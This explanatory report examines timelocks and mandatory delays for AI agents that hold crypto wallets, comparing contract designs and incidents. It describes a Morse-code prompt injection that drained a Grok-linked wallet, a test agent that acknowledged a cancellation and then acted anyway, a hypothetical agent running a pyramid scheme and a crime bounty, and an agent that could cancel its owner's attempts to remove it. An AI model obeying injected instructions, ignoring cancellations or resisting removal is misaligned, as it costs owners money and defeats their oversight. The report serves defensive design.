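# Mandatory delays and advance disclosure for AI agents that transact on blockchains

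## Why are an AI agent's blockchain transactions hard to stop or undo?

An on-chain agent is an AI system that can start blockchain transactions without a person approving each one. Most combine a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, with tools that read prices, call websites and move money out of a crypto wallet. People use them to trade tokens, to lend, and to pay other software for data or computing. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in matching copies. No single company runs the ledger of a public blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, so if an agent sends money to the wrong place, its owner has no operator to ask to reverse the payment.

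One proposed control is a mandatory delay, in which the agent announces a transaction, waits for a fixed time, and may execute it only if nobody cancels it first. A basic reason for the delay is that transactions normally run fast and people can do little about them afterwards.

### From a decision to a final transaction

Suppose an agent decides to swap $1,000 of a dollar-pegged token for ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. Its software turns the decision into an exact message specifying which address to call, how much to send, and what fee to pay. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, traces the basic difficulty to this step. A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, while Ethereum processes a given message in one fixed way and does not reverse the result.

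The agent then signs the message with a private key, a long secret number that controls the account. The network can check that the signature is valid, but not whether the owner wanted the payment. Algithami therefore calls signing power a bearer asset because, like cash, it belongs in practice to whoever holds it. By contrast, a website can limit or withdraw the access codes it issues. For example, Fortune (2026) reported a $116 million hack, unrelated to AI, of bitcoin owners who used Coldcard wallets, small devices for storing keys. A 2021 software update had made the wallets' recovery phrases guessable, and attackers reproduced the phrases on their own computers without touching the devices.

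The signed transaction goes to the mempool, a waiting area where outsiders can often see it before it enters a block. If a large purchase is about to push up a price, a trader who sees it can buy first and then sell to the purchaser at a profit, a practice called front-running. On Ethereum, an owner who spots a mistake at this stage can try to replace the transaction by sending another with the same sequence number and a higher fee. This works only if the replacement enters a block before the original, and Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds.

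The transaction later becomes final, which means nobody can practically undo it. This normally takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum, and Bitcoin users by convention wait for six blocks, about an hour. The owner can't use this wait to reverse the transaction, because the network's computers would have to abandon a block they have already accepted, and an ordinary user has no way to request that.

In the example, the agent makes the swap with a smart contract rather than a person. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs as written when called. Trading, lending and other financial services run by such programs instead of banks or brokers are called decentralised finance, or DeFi. One transaction can call several contracts in a row, so a borrowed sum can pass through an exchange and into a third contract before anyone sees a record of it.

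An ordinary blockchain account has a single key that can authorize any transaction from it. A smart account is a wallet that is itself a smart contract and can enforce rules on what its keys may do. Ethereum's ERC-4337 standard made such wallets easier to build. An owner can write "never send more than $500" into an agent's instructions, but the language model may misread or lose that text, or a stranger may give it contradictory instructions. The same limit in a smart account holds whatever the model outputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole field, argues more generally that as agents gain access to infrastructure, defences inside the model will prove inadequate and the surrounding system must supply its own.

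### Where a bank would have time

In older financial systems, a transaction passes through several institutions before it is complete. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists the stages of a securities trade: a quote becomes an order, then a trade, then a cleared obligation, then settlement, and finally a record that auditors can check. Most US share trades settle one business day after the parties agree on them. Ordinary transfers between US bank accounts often take a day or more, and a cardholder can dispute a payment weeks later. During that time, a broker can catch a mistyped order or a bank can freeze an account.

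Wire transfers and instant bank payments are also hard to recall once the money has arrived. Crypto transactions can sometimes be stopped, because exchanges can block customers and the issuers of stablecoins, tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, can often freeze the balance at a given address. But a freeze helps only while the money is still in that token and at that address, and it does not by itself return anything to the owner.

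Banks also check who is acting before they allow a transaction. Gong points out that a software agent cannot become a counterparty in conventional finance until somebody opens an account, passes identity checks and settles who is liable. A DeFi contract, by contrast, accepts calls from any address. Gong therefore expects agents to spread in DeFi first, but adds that this does not make DeFi safer.

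### How much agents transact

The most widely quoted count of AI agent payments comes from the crypto trading firm Keyrock. Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?* puts the total at 176 million payments worth just over $73 million, and ForkLog's *Keyrock Identifies Cryptocurrencies as Financial Base for AI Agents* gives the period as May 2025 to April 2026. The payments ran over x402, a standard from the exchange Coinbase that lets software pay for web services in stablecoins. The average payment was about 41 cents, but the median was between one and ten cents, and 76% of the activity fell below 30 cents, roughly the fixed fee on a card payment. The stablecoin USDC was used for 98.6% of the activity.

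Harvey wrote with Coinbase and two other companies that sell services for agents, which is a reason for some caution about the enthusiasm. Even so, according to the summary, the machine economy exists but "just isn't doing commerce yet". Allen and colleagues are more sceptical, and think the crypto industry has yet to show with numbers that its payment systems serve agents better than centralised ones.

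For a mandatory delay, the size of the payments matters more than their number. Nobody would delay a three-cent purchase of weather data for an hour so that a person could review it. The serious losses so far came from single transfers, the largest worth more than a million average x402 payments. Keyrock's total excludes token trades and gifts of that sort, so it is little help in estimating how much money agents could lose. Some agents already use wallets that could enforce a delay. According to Harvey, AI agents account for 37% of the transactions made through Safe, a popular smart-account wallet, on the Gnosis Chain network, and for over 75% on peak days.

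### Error, manipulation and stolen access

Lobstar Wilde was an agent with a wallet, a Twitter account and permission to amuse itself. It regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of a token that strangers had created in its name and sent the tokens to people who begged for money in its replies. In February 2026 it sent one of them everything it had, worth about $450,000 at the time (OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the sum at $441,000).

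The OECD entry attributes the loss to a misreading of the beggar's request. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's maker, Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), gives a different and more detailed explanation. The name of a tool call had exceeded a 200-character limit, so the agent's running conversation could no longer be loaded. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. It recovered its habits this way but not the state of its wallet, because it had never written down that the token's creators had given it 5% of the supply. It bought about $300 worth of tokens for the new beggar, then checked its balance and saw 52 million. It mistook all of them for the tokens it had just bought and sent them. There was no outside attack. Pash found out when people began tagging him online, after the tokens were gone. By luck, the publicity drove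 up trading, and the fees from it brought the wallet back above $300,000 by the end of the day.

Outsiders did cause the loss at Bankr, a service that carries out trades from plain-language messages and creates a wallet for every account on X that talks to its bot. One of these wallets belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 4 May 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, a user asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on to the bot. The decoded text was an order to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, and the bot reportedly obeyed it. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. In a prompt injection attack like this one, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model handles as part of its ordinary work. The recipient sold the tokens soon afterwards. Some of the money was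 later returned, but the transfer was not reversed on the blockchain.

Bankr had a second incident on 19 May. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that the company halted all transactions after users reported compromised wallets, and then found that an attacker had accessed 14 of them. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reported losses of up to $150,000 from a single wallet and $440,000 at three addresses linked to the attacker. The cause is disputed. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. Austen Allred, one of the victims, saw no sign of a login to his account and suspected stolen private keys. Bankr could stop further losses because it is a company running a service and could halt transactions on it. It could not reverse the transfers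 already made, so it promised to reimburse users.

AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, had its own wallet. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an attacker got into the bot's control dashboard at 2:00 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent prompts, which led the bot to send away 55.5 ETH, about $106,200. The bot's maintainer described the breach as unauthorised access to the dashboard, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). Some later accounts list it as an injection attack, which is partly right because the attacker did type prompts, but they did so through the owner's dashboard. The team paused the dashboard and moved its keys. The Block's article appeared at 2:11 p.m. New York time, about sixteen hours after the attack, so the theft was discovered within that time, though exactly when is unclear.

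In each case, somebody noticed the problem after the transfer. What makes a delay useful depends on the cause. During a delay, Lobstar Wilde's owner could easily have noticed that the agent was about to give away $450,000 instead of $300, but the agent could not have caught the mistake itself because it had treated the transfer as correct. When access is stolen, a delay helps only if the thief cannot use the stolen credentials to shorten it.

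### New routes to harm

An AI agent may harm other people as well as lose its owner's money. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that crypto gives AI systems ways to harm others that an agent with a bank account would not have. This is a position paper that relies on argument and examples and contains no experiments. Its argument starts from the features described above (no institution in control, no reversal), along with accounts that carry no names and contracts that pay out without either side having to trust the other.

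In the running example, an owner tells an agent to grow its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can remove the contract, so it may keep attracting victims after the agent has been switched off. Marino and Juels call this *autonomy*. *Anonymity* means that investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an AI was behind it. The agent then uses the proceeds to post a bounty for a crime. The bounty contract pays automatically on proof of the crime, so a criminal does not need to trust whoever posted it. This is *automaticity*.

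Marino and Juels call for research into guardrails made for agents: limits on funding and spending, wallets that need a co-signature from a human or a more trusted agent, reversible transactions, and kill switches in smart contracts. They also want platforms to ask for evidence of human approval when a transaction looks anomalous, and warn that agents might learn to persuade people to approve transactions without checking them. Their list does not include a waiting period, but one would fit. They distinguish between agents that receive a wallet from a developer and agents that work out how to get one. This matters for any such guardrail because a rule in a smart account binds an agent only if it has to use that account, and an agent that can generate a new key and persuade someone to fund it can avoid the rule.

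Blockchains are less immutable than their reputation suggests. The Ethereum community has rolled back its ledger at least once, some contracts contain escape hatches, and stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. Marino and Juels accept that such gaps make the harms milder, and note that their own proposed defences often rely on them. Another objection is that fears about AI error and misalignment are overblown and that better training may deal with these problems. The Lobstar Wilde case weakens that objection, because the software around the model failed, and a better-behaved model with the same gap in its memory could have sent the same tokens. Critics may also say that agents are only a new way to carry out old blockchain harms. Marino and Juels reply that agents add scale, a tendency to err and goals of their own. This is plausible for pyramid schemes run by the thousand, but less so for a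 theft like AIXBT's, where the thief used someone else's control panel. The disagreement matters little to whether a transaction should wait, because the money is lost either way.

### Announce, wait, execute unless cancelled

A mandatory delay, as the term applies here, has three steps:

1. The agent announces the transaction in full, including the recipient, the amount and any contract it will call. No assets move.
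2. A fixed time passes, the delay window. During it a guardian, meaning a person or program with the right to cancel, can strike the transaction out.
3. If nobody has cancelled, the transaction can execute exactly as announced.

The smart contracts that enforce this sequence, called timelocks, long predate AI agents, and developers built them mainly for protocols that people run. What sets the delay apart from neighbouring controls is what happens when nobody does anything. A gift like Lobstar Wilde's shows the difference:

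| Control | Rule | What would have happened to the $450,000 gift |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The account refuses anything above a set amount | A $1,000 cap stops it at once, with nobody watching |
| Allowlist | The account pays only addresses the owner has listed | The account refuses it, along with every other gift to a stranger |
| Prior approval | Nothing moves until a person signs | It waits for Pash, and so does every $300 gift |
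| Mandatory delay | The transaction executes after the wait unless a guardian cancels | It goes through late, unless someone looks and objects |

The cap works best in this case and is the simplest of the four options. However, a thief can still take many small sums, and a cap in dollars needs a trustworthy price for every token, which is hard to get for one that strangers created a week earlier. The cap also blocks large transfers that the owner wants. An allowlist suits an agent that pays the same five suppliers, but not one that looks for new trades. Prior approval is the strictest option, but it removes most of an agent's usefulness, and a person who has to approve two hundred payments a day will probably stop reading them.

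The delay lets unusual transactions through without anyone's permission, but it relies on somebody paying attention. Owners can combine it with the other controls, for instance by letting payments under a cap go through at once and making larger ones wait. With the reversible transactions that Marino and Juels propose, any attempt to undo a payment comes after it has gone through, when the recipient may already have sold the tokens, as the recipient of Grok's did. If an announced transaction is cancelled during the delay, the assets never leave the account.

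## How does a smart contract make a transaction wait?

A smart contract can make a transaction wait by using a timelock, which records what someone announced and when, and rejects any attempt to execute the transaction too early. The contract runs only when somebody sends it a transaction, so somebody must prompt it to release a payment after the delay. The code would work the same way for an AI agent's key as for any other, but the evidence on how well timelocks work comes from human-run systems.

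### Schedule, wait, execute

The company OpenZeppelin publishes free, widely copied contract code, including a timelock named TimelockController. According to the manual, OpenZeppelin's *Governance*, its usual job is to own another contract. Every maintenance change to that contract then has to wait, and users who dislike a change have time to take their money out. The timelock has four roles, which an agent's owner could assign like this:

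| Role | What its holder may do | Who might hold it for an agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Schedule a transaction | The agent |
| Canceller | Remove a scheduled transaction | The owner or another guardian |
| Executor | Execute a transaction after the wait | Anyone |
| Admin | Grant and withdraw the other roles | The timelock itself |

A transaction goes through these steps:

1. The proposer calls the contract's `schedule` function and gives the address to call, the amount of ether to send, the exact instruction, and a delay no shorter than the contract's minimum.
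2. The contract computes a hash of the transaction, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone changes a single digit. It stores the hash with the earliest execution time and writes the full details to the blockchain's public log.
3. Until the transaction executes, a canceller can call `cancel` with the hash, and the contract erases the record. A proposer may schedule the same transaction again, but the timer starts from zero.
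4. Once the earliest time has passed, an executor calls `execute` and supplies the full details again. The contract recomputes the hash and runs the transaction only if it matches a record whose time has come.

The hash prevents a proposer from announcing a $10 payment and then executing a $10,000 one. A transaction scheduled at time *t* with delay *d* can execute any time from *t + d*. TimelockController sets no deadline, so a transaction that nobody executes or cancels stays ready indefinitely. That may be harmless for a change to a protocol's settings, but it is riskier for an agent's trades, because a swap that made sense on Monday can lose money at Friday's price, and anyone allowed to execute it can choose when to do so.

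The contract also makes every initial proposer a canceller. OpenZeppelin warns that rival proposers could cancel each other's operations, including an operation to remove one of them. An agent with both roles could keep cancelling its owner's attempts to remove it, so the owner should take away the agent's canceller role. An optional admin can assign roles without delay while the owner is setting up the contract. This admin cannot shorten the wait, but could, without notice, take away every guardian's right to cancel. OpenZeppelin advises the admin to give up the role once the setup is complete.

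Only the timelock itself can change its minimum delay. To cut it from seven days to zero, someone has to schedule the change and wait seven days, during which a canceller can stop it. Transactions already in the queue keep their original times.

### A queue in front of a wallet

TimelockController can delay only what it controls, so it must hold the assets or have authority over them. The Delay Modifier adds a wait to an existing Safe, the smart-account wallet that many agents on Gnosis Chain already use. A Safe often requires several of its owners to sign a transaction, for instance three out of five, but the owners can also install modules, which are plugins that start transactions without the owners' signatures. A module is a convenient but dangerous way to give an agent access to a wallet.

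The developer group Gnosis Guild publishes the Delay Modifier as part of its Zodiac toolkit. The modifier goes between the module and the Safe. The module sends it the command it would otherwise send to the Safe, and the modifier queues the transaction instead of executing it. Zodiac Wiki's *Delay Modifier* presents it as a tool for DAOs (organisations whose members vote on a blockchain), which can use the wait to prepare for a change or to let members leave before it takes effect.

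The modifier stores the hash and arrival time of every item in a numbered queue, according to its source code on the blockchain-records site Gnosisscan. Anyone may execute the next item after a set time, called the cooldown. The modifier's owner can also make items expire a set time after the cooldown ends. Items execute in order, so one that has finished its cooldown still waits for those ahead of it. If a transaction fails, perhaps because the wallet holds too little money, it stays at the front and blocks the rest until it succeeds or expires, or the owner skips it.

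Gnosisscan lists five transactions for one copy of the modifier between October 2025 and January 2026. Each executed exactly 185 seconds after it entered the queue, which fits a three-minute cooldown. The regularity suggests that software sent the final command each time.

Suppose an owner sets a cooldown of 24 hours and lets an agent add transactions to the queue. By Monday evening it contains three:

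| Item | Queued | Transaction | Earliest execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Monday 09:00 | $200 to a data supplier | Tuesday 09:00 |
| 8 | Monday 15:00 | $40,000 to an unfamiliar address | Tuesday 15:00 |
| 9 | Monday 16:00 | $150 to a computing company | Tuesday 16:00 |

The owner notices item 8 at 20:00 on Monday and wants to stop it. The Delay Modifier cannot delete a single item. The owner can only move the queue's counter forward, and moving it to 9 drops item 7 as well, so the agent has to queue that $200 payment again. The owner could instead wait until Tuesday at 09:00, execute item 7, and then move the counter before item 8 becomes ready at 15:00. This saves the small payment but leaves only six hours to stop the large one. In TimelockController, the owner could cancel item 8 by itself.

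A careful owner would both skip item 8 and withdraw the agent's access. If the owner only skips the item, the agent can queue the same transfer again. Withdrawing access takes effect at once but doesn't affect items already in the queue. An owner who disabled the agent on Monday evening and did nothing else could still lose the $40,000 on Tuesday, since anyone, including the recipient, can execute an item when its turn comes.

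The owner of the modifier can also change the cooldown immediately. The code compares each queued transaction's age with the current cooldown, so a change affects everything already waiting. Raising the cooldown from one day to thirty would hold back the whole queue, which is useful in an emergency, but lowering it to zero would release it. The cooldown therefore limits the agent but not the owner or anyone who steals the owner's key.

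Both contracts publish a transaction's details when someone queues it, though *About fork of Zodiac Modules* describes a modified Delay Modifier for transactions whose data should stay confidential until execution.

### Veto and approval

In both designs a guardian has a veto, so a transaction goes through if the guardian does nothing. An approval rule would block it in that case. The documentation for Aave Arc, a lending market with legal compliance rules, describes a veto of this kind. After token holders voted for a change, guardians had two days to object on compliance grounds. If they did not, the change could take effect during the next five days. If it was not carried out by then, it expired and needed a new vote.

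If an agent's owner falls ill for a week, an approval rule leaves bills unpaid and trades undone. A veto rule keeps the agent working, but it also lets through whatever the agent announces, including the $40,000 transfer. An attacker has to steal enough signatures, or trick signers into providing them, to get past an approval rule, but can get past a veto rule if nobody notices and blocks the transaction within the delay window.

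If one key can cancel any transaction, a thief who steals that key can block the account forever. If cancelling takes as many signatures as spending, the owners may not gather them in time. The Timelock Guard from Optimism, an organisation that develops a network built on Ethereum, therefore varies the number of signatures needed to cancel. Cuesta Cañada (2026) explains in *Timelock Guard* that the first cancellation takes one signature, each further cancellation in a row takes one more, and a successful transaction resets the number to one. In a Safe that needs three of five signatures to spend, the requirement stops rising at three. Anyone with enough stolen keys to keep cancelling at that point could also block the Safe by refusing to sign, so a higher number would add little protection.

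Optimism's design combines approval with a veto. The owners sign first, the guard stores the signed transaction, and the Safe cannot execute it until the delay has passed. OpenZeppelin's administration service offered the same combination, according to *Timelock support in Defender Admin*. The wait after approval is meant to protect owners who misunderstood what they signed or whose keys were stolen. Cuesta Cañada thinks it would probably have prevented the hack of the exchange Bybit, where the attackers had obtained valid signatures. The drawback for an on-chain agent, as with any prior approval, is that a person would have to sign each transaction.

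Cuesta Cañada also criticises older timelocks for storing only a hash. The transaction details appear in the public log, but monitoring software often misses log entries, and attackers can sometimes make it miss them. Optimism's guard stores the full transactions and returns the whole list on request, which makes a guardian's job easier but the code more complicated.

### Different waits for different powers

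A single delay for every transaction would be too long for routine payments or too short for dangerous changes. IPOR's *Timelocks and Execution Delays* describes a system that sets delays by role for its Fusion vaults, contracts that pool depositors' money and invest it. IPOR recommends a 14-day delay for the owner, who appoints the other senior roles, and three days for the Atomist, who configures the vault. Guardians have no delay, but all they can do to a queued transaction is cancel it.

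The Alpha, an automated program that moves the vault's money, has no delay either. It can use only the protocols that slower roles have approved, within the limits they have approved. IPOR argues that making the Alpha wait would disrupt daily trading without adding protection, since the danger lies in the power to change those limits. This is probably the most useful idea here for AI agents, although the Alpha need not be an AI agent itself. It works only if the limits rule out serious mistakes. Lobstar Wilde had permission to give tokens to strangers, so a rule that allowed gifts without capping their size would have let the $450,000 gift through immediately.

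IPOR can also assign different delays to two accounts with the same role. In its example, a wallet that several people control with offline keys can act as Atomist immediately, while an automated program with the same powers must wait two days. An owner could likewise delay an AI agent's transactions and let people act sooner.

Such a system needs protection against its own administrators. If an owner with a 14-day delay could set that delay to zero, a thief with the owner's key would do so first. IPOR has three rules against this:

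- Administrators have to observe their own delay when they change anyone's delay, including their own.
- Each important role can have a minimum delay, and the contract rejects an attempt to give anyone the role with less. Lowering the minimum is itself an owner's decision and takes 14 days.
- A newly appointed account has to wait before it can use its role at all, so a thief cannot appoint a fresh account and act through it immediately.

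Under the third rule, a cut to a waiting period takes effect only after five days or the length of the cut, whichever is longer. Suppose a new owner account has to wait 14 days, and an administrator wants to reduce this to three. The reduction takes effect after 11 days, and an account appointed under the new rule then waits three more, so the total is still 14. An attacker therefore gains no time by shortening the wait first. If the cut is less than five days, the five-day minimum makes this slower than waiting out the original 14 days.

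IPOR sums up its approach as "Tightening security is fast; loosening security is slow." Safe Foundation's *Guardrail* (2025) describes a plugin for Safe wallets that applies the same principle to permissions for delegate calls, in which a wallet runs another contract's code as if it were the wallet's own, with full access to its assets. The plugin allows such calls only to contracts on a list. Adding a contract to the list starts a timer, for example 24 hours, and the owners can cancel the addition before the timer runs out. Removing a contract takes effect immediately. The rule covers transactions from modules as well as those the owners sign, so an agent cannot avoid it by using a module.

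The asymmetry makes sense because an owner who removes a harmless contract loses a day while adding it back, whereas an owner who permits a malicious one may lose everything in the wallet. An agent's owner could apply the same rule to new recipients or higher spending limits. The Safe Foundation presents Guardrail as an example to learn from, and advises against using it for a $100 million treasury without a professional audit. It also warns that a faulty plugin of this kind can lock owners out of their wallet, so they need a way to remove it. Removal must also be delayed, because otherwise a thief could use it to get around the plugin.

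According to IPOR's developer reference, guardians can cancel changes to a vault's settings but not changes to who holds which role. In the recommended setup, only the account that scheduled a role change can cancel it. If a thief schedules one with a stolen owner key, the guardians have 14 days' notice but cannot stop it through the queue, although depositors have time to withdraw. The minimum delays also apply only to new appointments, so an account that can already act immediately keeps that ability until someone grants it the role again with a delay.

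### When there is a faster path

An account's real delay is the shortest time in which anyone can move its money by any route. If transfers take seven days but the owner can switch off the delay after one, a thief with the owner's key can take the money in one day.

In *Self-locked assets for individuals*, a discussion on the Safe Foundation's forum, an investor who feared kidnapping asked for a wallet that would delay all transfers by a week, so that nobody could force an immediate transfer, but still allow immediate swaps on approved exchanges. The investor pointed out that a module could not guarantee the delay, because a Safe's owners can remove modules. A respondent proposed giving the Safe an owner address for which nobody has the key. A "trader" role could then use approved contracts immediately, while an "admin" role could do anything, but only through the Delay Modifier. The same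 arrangement would suit an AI agent as trader and its human owner as admin.

The payment-card service Gnosis Pay built a similar system. According to its documentation, the setup replaces the Safe's owner with an inaccessible address, and the customer acts through a Delay Modifier, typically with a three-minute wait. Coin Insider describes the delay as a way to let card payments settle before a customer could move the money elsewhere, which is a narrower purpose than catching theft.

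On 1 June 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in the code that controls who may add transactions to the queue, which let them queue withdrawals from other people's accounts. Two days later, Safe told users in *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* (2026) that the flaw affected version 1.1.0 of the Delay Modifier and two versions of a related Zodiac module for permissions. It did not affect the 1.0 versions of the Delay Modifier or Safe's own contracts. Safe advised most affected users to remove the module.

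CertiK counted 41 transactions that the attacker queued and then executed after the cooldown, according to its *GnosisPay Incident Analysis*. The three-minute delay worked but was too short to prevent the theft. In *Post-Mortem*, Gnosis's account of the incident, Youngman writes that monitoring first detected a large unauthorised transfer at 06:17 UTC and that the team identified the cause within two hours. He estimates that the attackers took about $1.5 million and made another $300,000 inaccessible. Gnosis covered its users' losses.

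The flaw had been in the shared Zodiac code since October 2023. Verichains found in *Gnosis Pay Exploit* that developers had fixed it in a newer, related library in February 2026, but the Delay Modifier still used the older one. No AI agent was involved, but an agent's wallet with the same module would have had the same weakness. A timelock adds code with power over the account, and in this case that code gave thieves a way in that a plain Safe did not have.

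The theft from Drift Protocol, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, shows what can happen without a timelock. On 1 April 2026, attackers took control of the exchange's administration and withdrew about $285 million, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026); Blockworks' *Velocity Token Transparency Filing* puts the loss at $295.7 million. Any two of the five signers on Drift's Security Council could make administrative changes with immediate effect, and the attackers had tricked two of them into giving approvals. The withdrawals took about 12 minutes.

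It is less clear whether anyone had removed a timelock before the theft. Drift had migrated the council to a new setup a few days earlier, on 26 March according to Blockworks and 27 March according to BlockSec. The analysis firm TRM Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), said that this migration "eliminated the protocol's last line of defense", which implies that the old council had a timelock. BlockSec and Blockworks report only that the new one had none. In its own timeline, reproduced in Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*, Drift describes the migration as a planned change of members and does not mention a timelock.

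BlockSec argues that a timelock would have given people time to spot and block the transfer of control. That seems right, provided that someone with the power to cancel the transfer had read the announcement. A notice that an unknown address was about to take control of the exchange would have been conspicuous, and three of the five signers had not approved the transfer.

Drift did have delays elsewhere. According to Blockworks, proposals by its token holders went through a four-day vote, a two-day cooldown and another two-day wait. The Security Council could bypass that process in an emergency, and the attackers acted through the council. The exchange has since reopened as Velocity. It has three tiers of administrator keys, and changes made with the middle tier must now pass through a timelock.

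## What delays have been proposed for AI agents in particular?

Developers have designed few delays specifically for AI agents, though an owner could already put an ordinary timelock in front of an agent's wallet. Most of the controls that wallet makers and researchers have published for agents either cap what an agent may do or ask a person to approve its actions, and any transaction that passes the check goes through immediately.

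### Bardo's Warden

The most detailed proposal for agents is a delay called Warden. It is part of the specification for Bardo, a planned system for running AI agents that manage money in DeFi. A developer publishes the specification on GitHub under the name wpank. Bardo's *Defense-in-Depth* requires an agent to announce every transaction that would change anything on the blockchain, including the transaction's full instructions, and then wait between 30 seconds and 24 hours before executing it.

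Bardo's *Threat Model* sets longer delays for riskier operations, with ten minutes for the standard tier, 24 hours for the high tier, and an "elevated" tier in between. For example, connecting a vault to another protocol requires a 24-hour wait, because a malicious connection could siphon off the depositors' money. Bardo also favours the longer tiers for agents that manage vaults, since ten minutes is too short to catch a strategy that goes wrong gradually.

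Cancelling a transaction requires a key separate from the agent's and the owner's. Bardo's *Glossary* (2026) gives this key to a program called the MonitorBot and, optionally, to guardians the owner picks. Elsewhere in the specification, the owner can also cancel, presumably as one of these guardians. The MonitorBot has to be online all the time, which makes its key easier to steal, so it is sensible that the key can only block transactions. Announced transactions still go through if the MonitorBot is down and no guardian is watching.

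Warden does not run today. The glossary, last updated on 8 March 2026, marks it as "optional/deferred", and the threat model lists finishing it as future work. Bardo's developers also trust it less than their other defences. They class it with the protections that an attacker might bypass through prompt injection, and describe these protections as "useful, often sufficient, but not relied upon alone".

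They rely more on a smart contract called the PolicyCage, which holds fixed limits. It rejects a transaction that would use an unapproved asset, put too much of the portfolio into one protocol, or leave a loan with too little collateral. The agent's own software also prevents a trading tool from running without a single-use permit, which the safety code issues only after checking the limits. According to the threat model, an attacker who breaks one layer could take at most the smallest of three amounts: the spending limit on the agent's key, the share of the vault that one rebalancing may move, and a daily cap. Suppose the key can spend $1,000 a day, one rebalancing may move 10% of a $200,000 vault ($20,000), and the daily cap is $5,000. The attacker could then take $1,000, and another $1,000 the next day if nobody had noticed.

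Putting the fixed limits first seems right, but the threat model depends too much on Warden, which nobody has built yet. It lists the delay and the right to cancel as the primary defences against a hijacked agent that manages a vault, and lists the delay first among the defences against a break-in to the hardware that stores the keys. Until Warden exists, an owner would have to rely on the defences ranked second, such as simulation and the contract limits.

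### Delays inside the wallet's software

Slowlyy is a wallet that delays every outgoing transfer and lets the owner veto it during the wait. Its white paper, *Transaction governance before final settlement*, describes a live version with a 30-minute delay on a test network, where the tokens have no value. A main-network version, still in development, would let users choose a delay between 3 and 30 days.

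Slowlyy began with a wallet that delays transfers for people who fear theft, coercion or their own mistakes, and its white paper extends the delay to AI agents. An agent would request a payment, and a person or an automated policy could veto it before it became final. The agent features appear only as "potential" items at the end of the roadmap, which means Slowlyy has so far tested its delay on transfers by people.

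The roadmap also includes a signed receipt for a pending payment. It would show that someone had requested the payment, that the wallet held enough money at the time, and that the delay had begun. A seller's software could read the receipt and start preparing an order. However, the buyer could still cancel, or the payment could fail at the end of the delay, so a seller who shipped goods based only on a receipt would be taking a considerable risk.

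It is unclear what enforces Slowlyy's delay. The white paper attributes the checks to "the system" and describes no smart contract. The design requires a more trustworthy time source than the clock on the user's device, and would block a payment if the time sources disagreed. A timelock contract would not need this precaution, because it can read the time from the blockchain, so Slowlyy may well rely on an app or a server to hold the transfer back. In that case, a thief who obtained the private key could load it into another wallet and pay immediately.

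WAIaaS, an open-source wallet for AI agents, also delays payments in software, but its developer explains how. Wallet Guy, in *4-Tier Security Model*, describes a program that runs in the background on the owner's computer. The agent gets no private key. It gets a temporary pass to the program, which checks each request against the owner's rules before it makes a payment. The owner chooses the thresholds, and the post gives this example:

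| Size of payment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to $100 | Goes through at once |
| $100 to $500 | Goes through at once, and the owner gets a notification |
| $500 to $2,000 | Waits 15 minutes, and can be cancelled |
| Over $2,000 | Waits until the owner approves it |

The delay therefore covers only a narrow range of medium-sized payments. Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 gift and the theft from AIXBT would both have needed the owner's approval under these settings. A hijacked agent could avoid the delay by splitting its payments. It could send ten payments of $500 without delay, reaching the example's daily limit of $5,000, although the owner would get ten notifications. WAIaaS can also block tokens, recipients and contracts that the owner has not listed, which would make such a theft harder.

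Changing the rules takes a master password, which the agent never sees. The post mentions no wait for a change that loosens them, so a thief with the password could presumably raise the $100 threshold and then pay immediately. IPOR's system does delay such changes. Wallet Guy argues that an attacker with access to the server could not approve a large payment without the owner's key. That is true of the approval step, but an attacker who fully controlled the computer might be able to alter the program that performs the check.

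Tests on AI agents outside blockchains show why it matters where an action is checked. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a worker program received an order to cancel an action it was about to carry out, acknowledged the order, and then sent the action anyway. The action took effect in both runs that relied on the cancellation alone. It also took effect in a run that stopped the worker from gaining new authority, because the action was already on its way. The two runs that added a check at the destination rejected it. The researchers staged this sequence to isolate the cause, so the tests show how a cancellation can fail but not how often it does.

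For a payment, the destination is the account that holds the money. A smart account that checks for a cancellation can block a cancelled payment regardless of what the agent's software does. WAIaaS checks one step earlier, before signing, which is enough as long as nothing else can sign for the account.

### Time to withdraw an agent's authority

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a delay for a narrower purpose. Their framework gives each agent an identity tied to a human owner, who grants it permissions that expire. For example, an owner might let an agent trade up to $50,000 over 30 days. The owner can revoke the permission early, but the revocation is itself a blockchain transaction, so a bad trade the agent has just sent could be processed first. An attacker who can influence the order of transactions may be able to ensure this.

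Their remedy is a "challenge window" for trades above a set size. A wallet contract would refuse to execute such a trade until a number of blocks, Δ, had passed since its submission. Δ has to be larger than λ, the number of blocks that a revocation needs to become final. In their example, trades over $10,000 wait 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, and finality takes 20 blocks:

1. At block 0, the agent submits a $50,000 trade.
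2. At block 5, the owner revokes the agent's permission.
3. At block 25, the revocation becomes final.
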